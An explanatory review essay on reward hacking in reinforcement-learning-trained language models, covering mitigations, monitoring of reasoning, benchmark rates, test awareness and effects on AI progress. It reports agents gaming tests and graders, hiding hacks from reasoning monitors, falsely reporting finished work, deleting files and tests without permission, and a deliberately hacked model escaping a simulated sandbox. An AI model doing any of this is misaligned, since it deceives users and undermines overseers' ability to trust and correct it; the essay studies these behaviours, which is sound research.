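In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts and usually reasons before answering. To test set-ups closer to this, Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to do so as the inoculation line. When GPT-4.1 was trained on false answers it had written itself, prompts containing the exact line still led to misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Similar lines and lines with the opposite meaning no longer triggered misaligned answers. Learning from its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

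None of these experiments used reinforcement learning on hackable tasks, and most of the training data was far more harmful than a cheated unit test, so they don't establish that Anthropic's models have the same hidden problem. But they are a good reason to test a model in settings that resemble its training, which for a coding agent means its everyday work. Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to expose the problem. Two of the conditionally misaligned GPT-4o models did about as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

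### Telling models not to cheat

Developers could also forbid cheating, which is the opposite of inoculation. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models disavowed cheating strategies when asked about them, so they could apparently identify these strategies as ones users didn't want. METR tested several additions to a task's prompt and measured how often the model hacked with each.

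| Addition to the prompt | Attempts with hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Request to solve the task only in ways its designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| Request not to cheat | 80% |
| Request not to reward hack | 70% |
| Request to take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's researchers | 70% |

No wording came close to stopping the hacking. The differences between wordings may mean little. With 20 attempts per wording, for instance, rates of 70% and 80% would be only two attempts apart.

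Later reports are more encouraging. Poolside found that an instruction reduced hacking by a checkpoint especially prone to it. At Meta, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues tested instructions while training four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on difficult programming problems for 500 steps. The prompt described the three hacks from Anthropic's experiment, and its wording ranged from requesting them to forbidding them. Forbidding the hacks delayed hacking and made it less common, but every model still learned to hack.

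The Meta researchers also ran each submission through a stricter evaluator that blocked the three hacks. During training, the pass rate rose on the ordinary tests but stayed near zero under the stricter evaluator. Forbidding the hacks therefore reduced misbehaviour without teaching the models to solve the problems. The problems may have been too hard for models of this size, which would have left few honest solutions to reinforce.

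When the prompt forbade hacking but training rewarded it, the models' written reasoning often left out the hack or presented it as legitimate. After training, one model could still identify the three tricks as reward hacking, yet it described its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking. Inoculation is meant to avoid rewarding a model for doing what it has just been told not to do.

A hack that one model learned in training can also spread to models that never had that training. The Meta researchers gave other models, as reference code, ten submissions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned the settings-file hack. Claude Opus 4.7 then produced confirmed hacks in 85% of its submissions, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Having a model review the code before delivery reduced hacks, but separate reviewers sometimes also rejected genuine solutions.

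### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can search this text for signs of cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a second model read the reasoning of a model working on coding tasks. This caught far more hacking than looking at the model's actions alone, and the monitor could be weaker than the model it was checking. The model sometimes stated its plan openly. In excerpts that Rogero reproduces, it writes "Let's hack" after working out how to make a test pass without running the real check.

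Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, even if the model still cheats, so the reasoning can become less informative. Monitoring the reasoning is therefore safest when developers use it to find faulty environments and repair them. Monitoring alone doesn't improve a model's skill, but training in a repaired environment might.

Reasoning can also fail to reveal hacks even when training hasn't penalised it. In another of the Meta experiments, the models learned about the hacks from documents, and the training prompt didn't mention hacking. The reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the two Qwen models' confirmed hacks and nearly all of the Llama and Gemma models'.

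Some researchers instead examine the network's internal activity, and Højmark and colleagues cite two examples from Anthropic. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of this activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled attempts, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found an internal representation of the grader and suppressed it, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The lower reward may mean that the model had been earning some of its score by catering to the grader. Suppression may also have damaged useful reasoning, since working out what a grader rewards can help a model do the task properly.

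### Measuring whether a model works for its grader

Scores alone can't reveal whether a model is reward-seeking, meaning guided by what it believes its grader wants. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested for this by changing what models believed about the grader. In one test, a model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and it had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The experiment worked like this:

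1. The researchers described two opposite worlds. In the first, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the second, the preferences are swapped.
2. A language model turned each description into thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents covered what the grader and the leadership preferred, but not how AI models behaved, so that the model couldn't simply imitate them.
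3. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of documents.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each broke its promise.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might not believe it or might realise it was being tested. The documents also had to describe someone whose preferences conflicted with the grader's, because in early trials that changed only one party's preference, models assumed that the others would agree. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

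The researchers applied the test to two checkpoints of o3, from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Percentages can't move far once they are near 0 or 100, so for most of their tests Højmark and colleagues measured the gap in log-odds:

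Δ = log[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − log[R₂ / (1 − R₂)],

where R₁ and R₂ are the rates for the two copies. By this measure, the gap in the table grows from about 0.75 to 4.2. Believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the odds that the early checkpoint would break its promise, and multiplied them by about 68 for the late one.

The other tests used coding-style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The tendency to side with the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership rose during the o3 run, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. The results changed little when the documents set two other parties against each other. The researchers had also checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, it identified the right party each time.

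Training a model to hack had an even larger effect. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 percentage points to 86.

The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so these figures are weak evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released. The rise also varied between tasks. In the promise test, both copies of the early checkpoint broke their promise much less often after reading the documents than the checkpoint had before, so the documents themselves seem to have made honesty more prominent.

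This method measures reward seeking but does not reduce it. Reward seeking rose during a run meant to make o3 more capable, so it can evidently grow alongside skill. It can harm capability when the grader is wrong, because a reward-seeking model will follow the grader anyway. Højmark and colleagues also point out that training against a bad behaviour may only teach the model what graders want in that setting. The behaviour could then return elsewhere, much as it did in the experiments on conditional misalignment.

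### Anthropic's repairs and its deliberately hacked model

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes what the company did when its production models started to learn from flawed rewards. In February, during training of Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. It had also learned to raise a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, and changed the environments.

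By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In some runs it had also accidentally trained on the model's reasoning, which it tries to avoid. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings, and put them back only after repairing them. Some flaws still got through, sometimes because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

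To find out what this work might have prevented, Anthropic trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 real environments that it knew to be hackable, then tested the model in simulations, some of them based on recent security incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked other companies' simulated systems. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor the public models Anthropic tested behaved as badly.

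The misbehaviour was narrower than in the 2025 experiment and was aimed at getting a high score. The model appeared well behaved in tests that had no clear grader, and Anthropic found no sign that it sabotaged research. The two experiments used different models and environments, and the hacking began in different ways, so it is hard to tell why the results differ.

Neither of Anthropic's comparisons separates the effect of cheating from the effect of the extra training. Doing so would require training a second copy of the model for equally long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments. The simulations also weren't designed to measure how much skill the model had lost through cheating.

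Anthropic also found that adding environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce hacking and reward seeking, but it did not report how this affected capability. It is also unclear how long such improvements last. When Anthropic had AI agents develop training to correct ten alignment failures, it didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

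### Putting the cheating in a removable part

When developers penalize flagged rollouts, a hack that the monitor misses still earns the full reward, so training can push the model towards hacks the monitor can't detect. This problem gets worse as training goes on. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative called GRAFT in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, which appeared on Anthropic's research blog in October.

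GRAFT uses an adapter, a removable set of parameters attached to the model. A monitor checks each attempt during training. If it detects a hack, the resulting update changes only the adapter, so the rest of the model doesn't learn from that attempt. Developers remove the adapter when training ends, which should also remove what the model learned from the detected hacks.

In the researchers' experiments, removing the adapter could also prevent hacks that the monitor could not detect, probably because different hacks draw on some of the same tendencies. Once the adapter supplies those tendencies, training puts less pressure on the rest of the model to develop them, even when a particular hack goes unnoticed.

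The models still learned the intended task, which makes GRAFT one of the few methods here with direct evidence that it can suppress hacking without losing the skill the training was meant to teach. But its developers have so far tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

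## How often current models hack, and whether the rate is falling

Published hacking rates for current models run from under 1% to over 60%, and the same model's rate can vary widely between benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in about 4% of runs on one benchmark and about 30% on another. Several of the lowest rates belong to very recent models, which suggests that the rate may be falling. But the figures are hard to compare, because researchers count different things as hacks and a model's rate also depends on how hard the tasks are and whether it recognises them as a test.

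### The Gray Swan tracker

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan put online in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives the average cheating rate for each of 20 models across 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

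The table gives nine of the results. The results for the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan's own page, and the rest come from Faisal.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

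OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Rates also appear to be falling within companies. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models all had rates below 20%, far lower than Gemini 3.8 Flash's. The Google comparison is rougher because Flash is a faster, cheaper line.

These rates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its small lead over Gemini 4 Neon may be chance. The average also doesn't show how cheating is spread across scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of its runs in every scenario.

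Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so they stay out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a possible conflict of interest.

### Do stronger models hack more or less?

The tracker can't show whether more capable models hack more, because its models also differ in many other ways. Other studies have conflicting results. Rogero notes that Cursor found more hacking in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) also found more hacking in more capable models, except among Claude models. A third benchmark found less hacking in more capable models.

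That third benchmark comes from Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*. They had agents build 30 pieces of software from written specifications. The smallest was a program of about 1,500 lines for reading a common data format, and the largest was an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could run one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A second, hidden set combined the same features, as real use would. The measure of hacking is the gap

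Δ = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests.

In about 2,000 runs, both strong and weak models learned to pass nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, had smaller gaps. The gap also tended to grow with task size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

Some of these gaps came from plain cheating. One agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the search selected the table because it scored higher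 on the visible tests, so the developer ended up with the table instead of a partly working compiler.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, features worked separately but failed together, as in a database program that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say that the agent that wrote it wasn't deliberately hacking, and its failure is closer to an honest error that weak tests missed. Models make fewer such errors as they get better at programming, so the gap between visible and hidden test scores would shrink even if their tendency to cheat stayed the same. *SpecBench* is therefore good evidence that visible tests overstate the work of weaker models more than that of stronger ones, but weak evidence that stronger models cheat less.

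*ImpossibleBench* avoids this confusion by altering the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require a prime-checking function to return false for 7. The agent is told to follow the instructions when the two conflict, so it can pass only by breaking a rule.

This makes cheating easy to count, but the count depends on how often a model's attempts succeed as well as how often it tries. Suppose two models each try to cheat on half of the tasks. If the stronger one succeeds in 90% of its attempts and the weaker one in 40%, their measured rates are 45% and 20%. Because honest work can never pass, the benchmark also measures how models behave when the incentive to cheat is unusually strong.

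The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) suggests that how often a model hacks depends on its training as well as its capability. Its multi-step tasks require tools and include processing data, reconstructing files and making programs faster. Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model with much more reinforcement learning. According to Zhao and colleagues, the exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two models differ in other ways too, but a gap this large suggests that a developer's training choices can change the rate by more than a factor of ten.

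### How the method of counting changes the rate

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, reports an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks for the security company Dreadnode. With an ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the task without cheating only 26.1% of the time. The same runs can therefore support several headlines:

- Cheating accounted for 37.1% of passes.
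- About 15% of all runs passed by cheating, which is the difference between the two averages.
- The models' "cheat propensity" was 33.0%, a figure that apparently includes failed attempts to cheat.

Kouremetis contrasts these figures with an audit by NIST, which found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. NIST's figure is a share of all logs, so the fairer comparison is with the 15% figure, which is still about 50 times as high. Different models, access to the internet and more thorough auditing could all contribute to the difference.

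The prompt also affects how often models cheat. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the propensity to cheat fell to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and models shifted from searching the web to probing the test system. A rate measured with a strict prompt may not apply to users whose prompts don't forbid cheating.

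### Easier tests

A model has less reason to cheat on a task it can do honestly. Suppose a model cheats on half of the tasks it can't solve and on none of the others. If it can solve 60% of a benchmark, it cheats on 20% of the tasks. A later version that can solve 90% cheats on only 5%, even though it is just as likely to cheat on a task it can't solve. If this version can solve only 60% of a harder benchmark, it cheats on 20% of the tasks again.

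Thaman's results fit this account, since some models that didn't hack on the standard tasks did so on harder variants. Difficulty doesn't explain all hacking, though. Cursor's tests in a sealed environment suggest that models also looked up fixes for bugs they could have repaired themselves. Still, the hacking rate on a fixed set of tasks may fall partly because the tasks have become easy for the models.

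METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) looked at much harder work, and METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it, according to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

One of METR's sources was MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents have to recreate a complex program without seeing its code, which for some tasks would take a person weeks. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its runs on an early version, sometimes by trying to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. That figure includes hacks that failed, and an early version of a benchmark may have more loopholes than a finished one. Still, it is about 20 times the rate that Gray Swan measured for Opus 5.5, though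 the difference in tasks may explain as much of that gap as the difference in models.

METR also drew on published incidents and private reports from the companies. These can show that a behaviour happens but not how often. METR put little weight on benchmarks that measure how inclined a model is to misbehave, a category that includes Gray Swan's test.

### Recognising a test

A model might also cheat less because it detects that it is being watched. The most direct evidence is a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which peralice calls very tentative. The experiment took a honeypot, a task with a deliberately tempting shortcut, and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

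| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to Fable 5.1's cheating but cut Fable 5.2's by about four fifths. If Fable 5.2 recognises Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, its 4.1% cheating rate there may understate how much it cheats elsewhere. But even without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1, so some of the improvement may be real, or Fable 5.2 may have recognised the honeypot in some of those runs without being told.

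Test recognition is a weaker explanation for Opus 5.5's rate. Fable 5.2 seemed to be the first model whose cheating changed when the prompt mentioned a test, yet Opus 5.5 had the same rate on Gray Swan's tracker. On peralice's unfinished benchmark, Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs and Fable 5.2 in about 10%, so the measured rate depends heavily on the choice of scenarios.

Anthropic examines its models' internal activity for awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts of simulated conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made. The figure was 32% for Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

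Recognising a test can make it possible for a model to cheat. Rogero describes runs in which Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require web research, and then looked for the answer key online. It recovered the answers in two runs and failed in 16 others.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how six models at OpenAI responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate considerably, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The line added to Fable's honeypot mentioned both a benchmark and what it measured. The mention of what it measured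 may have mattered more, which would fit with reward seeking.

### Hidden hacks or better training?

Measured rates would also fall if models became better at hiding their hacks. Zhao and colleagues cite TRACE, a test with 517 records of agents at work and 54 kinds of hack. GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the hacks in it. Reading a model's reasoning helps, but Thaman found an explicit rationale for the hack in only 72% of cases, and AISI found that models often cheat without mentioning it.

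In the Fable 5.2 runs that a grader flagged, the model claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, which made a material difference to the solution. Its explanations sounded so honest that peralice first took the flags for errors.

Hidden hacks probably can't explain the whole improvement, though. Suppose Gray Swan's method caught 63% of Opus 5's hacks. If Opus 5.5 hacked as often as Opus 5 and still scored 4.1%, the method must have caught only about 18% of its hacks. A drop that large between successive models is possible, but no direct evidence supports it.

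Better training is therefore probably part of the explanation. Developers' repairs and penalties can reduce hacking, and Thaman's comparison also suggests that training strongly affects the rate. The evidence lacks a comparison of one model trained with and without these measures, on hard tasks that it doesn't recognise as a test.

### What happens in ordinary use

Records of real work avoid some of these problems because the tasks are genuine and users aren't trying to catch the agent out. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports on Transluce's study of 8,600 coding agent sessions, some from the public SWE-chat collection and the rest from Transluce's own work. The study looked for agents overstating their success and for agents evading monitoring or review, and found severe cases of each in around 2% of sessions.

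In one session, an agent updating a project's tests couldn't convert one of them, so it deleted that test. It noted the deletion in its reasoning but told the user that the tests had been converted. Other agents changed a project's main version without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

This measure differs from a benchmark's hacking rate. It can include agents that overstate their success without exploiting any score, and it misses hacks that leave no trace in the session. The effect on the user is similar, though, because unfinished work appears finished.

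False reports do damage, and checking for them takes time. Suppose a severe false report takes four hours to discover and repair. If 2% of sessions contain one, the average loss is about five minutes per session. A user who spends ten minutes checking every session spends about twice as much time as the false reports would have taken. Skipping the checks is still risky, because some errors take up far more than four hours.

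For *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, the Reward Hacking in the Wild project collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents and had a language model classify them. The model rated 17.1% as significant, meaning that recovery took real effort, and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. It labelled only 6.0% as reward hacking. Far more involved agents doing more than the user had asked. Nobody has verified these reports, and people rarely post about sessions that went well, so the complaints can't show how common such problems are.

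### What can be said about the trend

The best-supported claim is that, on fixed sets of fairly ordinary tasks, the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat less than most rivals, and Anthropic's latest cheat less than their immediate predecessors. This probably reflects a real improvement, though part of it may come from newer models finding the tasks easier and recognizing that they are being tested. There is no comparable evidence that hacking has become rarer on the hardest tasks models attempt. To find out, evaluators would have to give each new model tasks about as hard for it as the old ones were for its predecessor.

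Low rates for single agents may not hold for groups either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted, and 34% still cheated if an AI reviewer had rejected it. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with no record of earlier attempts, where 70% of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Companies increasingly run agents in teams, so testing one agent at a time could miss much of the problem.

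A hacking rate that looks low to a user can be high for a developer, because reinforcement learning samples the same task many times and can reinforce a single undetected hack. If a model hacks in 0.8% of attempts, the chance of at least one hack in 64 attempts is about 40%. At 4.1%, it is about 93%. Hacks cluster in certain tasks, so these figures would be too high for most tasks and too low for a few.

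## How much reward hacking slows AI progress overall

Reward hacking hinders every developer that uses reinforcement learning to some extent, but no study seems to have measured how much it slows AI progress overall. People who think the slowdown is large mostly argue from how training works. The main evidence against their view is how fast AI advanced in 2026.

### The bottleneck argument

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, calls hacking "one of the bottlenecks slowing down continued RL scaling". RL scaling means improving a model by spending more compute on reinforcement learning. The post makes the claim in passing and gives no figures. ByteDance's attempt to scale up preference training is one case that fits. Adding five million prompts brought no gain until the team discarded nine tenths of them and changed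 the order of training.

The Qwen Team makes the broader claim in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward function stays effective as a model improves. In the team's view, a good reward must scale to a full training run, reflect what the user wants, and stay accurate while a model is learning to exploit it. Most rewards meet only two of these requirements. Unit tests scale well and are fairly hard to fool, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. AI judges also scale well and can assess more, but a stronger model learns to exploit them. Human experts are accurate and hard to fool, but there aren't enough of them to grade a training run.

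The team therefore expects training to go in cycles. A verifier helps the model improve until the model hacks it or passes nearly everything, and progress then stalls until someone improves the verifier. If so, reward hacking will repeatedly slow progress, by an amount that depends on how long each repair takes. The team's own monitor removed nearly all the detected shortcuts from one model.

The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it always gives the right answer. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a developer only has to check the programs its model writes and can ask the model for a proof with each one.

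Scientific research is especially hard to reward because often nobody knows the right answer in advance. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research, mostly in machine learning. Of these, 83% had published code, but only 38% had the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Nine worked in a closed loop, using the results of one round to choose the next. Only one of those nine had an externally validated check inside the loop, and that system predates language-model agents. Ding and colleagues conclude that verifying what these systems claim is now harder than getting them to finish a research task.

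These percentages measure what developers disclosed. A company could keep its records private and still check its results carefully, so the survey can't be used to estimate lost progress.

### The pace of progress in 2026

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing staff and reviewing internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

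| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR thought AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This finding counts against reward hacking being a severe obstacle at Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including details of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how much attention METR gave to hacking.

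The pace could have doubled even if hacking wasted a fifth of Anthropic's potential progress both before and after October 2025, so the doubling doesn't show that hacking wastes little. But it limits how much the wasted share can have grown. If that share had gone from zero to half, everything else would have had to speed up fourfold for the pace to double. So there is little sign yet that the slowdown from hacking grows quickly as models improve, which is one way to read the Qwen Team's claim.

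METR's estimate relies partly on benchmarks, and cheating can inflate their scores. Pretraining loss avoids this problem because the model takes no actions during the measurement and has no tests to edit. A developer takes text that the model hasn't seen, records the probability p that the model gives to each token that actually comes next, and averages −log p, so better predictions give a lower loss. The result can still mislead if some of the text was in the training data after all.

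*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, measured on code from the company's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between) fell by about 2% a year and then by about 14% a year.

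Part of this may be a one-time recovery. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. On this account, the company fixed the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used compute it previously couldn't use well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data.

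A bigger limitation is that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Fast progress in pretraining shows that reward hacking wasn't holding back AI as a whole, but reinforcement learning could still have been working far below its potential.

The years before 2026 are more informative about reinforcement learning because OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz infers that almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

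Reinforcement learning therefore produced large capability gains in the same period in which the LessWrong post called hacking a bottleneck. The o3 model was itself known to hack, and the post cites a METR test in which it tried to do so in 1 to 2% of its attempts at two sets of tasks. Hacking may have inflated a few of the benchmark results behind the capability scores, but it is unlikely to explain a gain that appeared across so many tests.

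In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's recent acceleration was a delayed version of OpenAI's. nostalgebraist observes that each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, OpenAI's when it introduced reasoning models in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both jumps, METR has given too much credit to AI's help with research, and reinforcement learning has been even more productive than METR's account implies.

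### Proof checkers as rewards

If reward hacking is a major brake, progress should be fastest where rewards are hardest to game. Formal mathematics has the most secure rewards available. Lean is a programming language in which people can write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. It can serve as a training reward as follows:

1. A person or a model translates a mathematical problem into a formal statement.
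2. The model in training writes a proof of that statement in Lean.
3. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results.
4. The model earns 1 if the kernel accepts the whole proof and 0 if it doesn't.

Ding and colleagues call proof assistants of this kind sound and deterministic. Unless the kernel has a bug, it accepts only valid proofs, and it always gives the same result for the same proof. A confident tone doesn't affect that result. Memorising test cases doesn't help either, because a theorem can cover infinitely many cases, not just the sample that a test suite checks.

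This is an exception to the Qwen Team's claim about fixed rewards, because the kernel's rules don't have to change as models get stronger. Developers still need a growing supply of harder problems.

The software around the kernel can still have loopholes. Lean lets a user write "sorry" in place of a missing part of a proof, and the file still compiles, with a warning. A user can also add new axioms, including false ones. A grader that checks only whether the file compiles would reward both tricks. Developers can prevent this by having the grader run Lean's command for listing the axioms a proof relies on, and reject any proof that relies on an unexpected one.

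A misstated theorem is harder to catch. The twin prime conjecture says that for every number N, there is a prime p greater than N for which p + 2 is also prime. Suppose the translator writes this instead:

For every N, there is a p such that, if p > N, then p and p + 2 are both prime.

A model can prove this by choosing p = 0. Zero is never greater than N, so the "if" condition is false, which makes the whole conditional true. Lean correctly accepts the one-line proof, but the proof has nothing to do with primes. Lean's conventions can cause similar accidents. For example, subtraction on its natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may not mean what its author intended.

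In training, a statement that is accidentally trivial rewards the model for a trick, and one that is accidentally false can waste compute on a search for a proof that doesn't exist. The worst case is probably an automatic translator that makes the same error in thousands of problems, because looking for that error would then earn reward across the whole set. Li and colleagues found that shared errors like this did far more damage than errors specific to one problem.

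People can guard against misstated theorems by settling the statement before the model starts and reading it carefully. This is far easier than reading the proof, since a theorem may take ten lines to state and thousands to prove, though the reader also has to check the definitions. Plenty of mathematicians will check the statement of a famous problem, but nobody can check every statement in a large training set.

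### Is progress fastest where cheating is hardest?

In 2026, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. gw guesses that it was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model that shared its pretraining. Ding and colleagues describe earlier discoveries that relied on an automatic check. AlphaTensor, which looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, accepts only algebraically valid answers, and FunSearch made mathematical advances by running every program its language model proposed through an evaluator.

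Results in chemistry have been less clear-cut. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported making dozens of inorganic compounds in 2023, but critics later questioned how it had identified them. In the developers' tests of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell the agent's correct results from its flawed ones. Both cases are old by AI standards, but they show that a field can produce results faster than it can check them.

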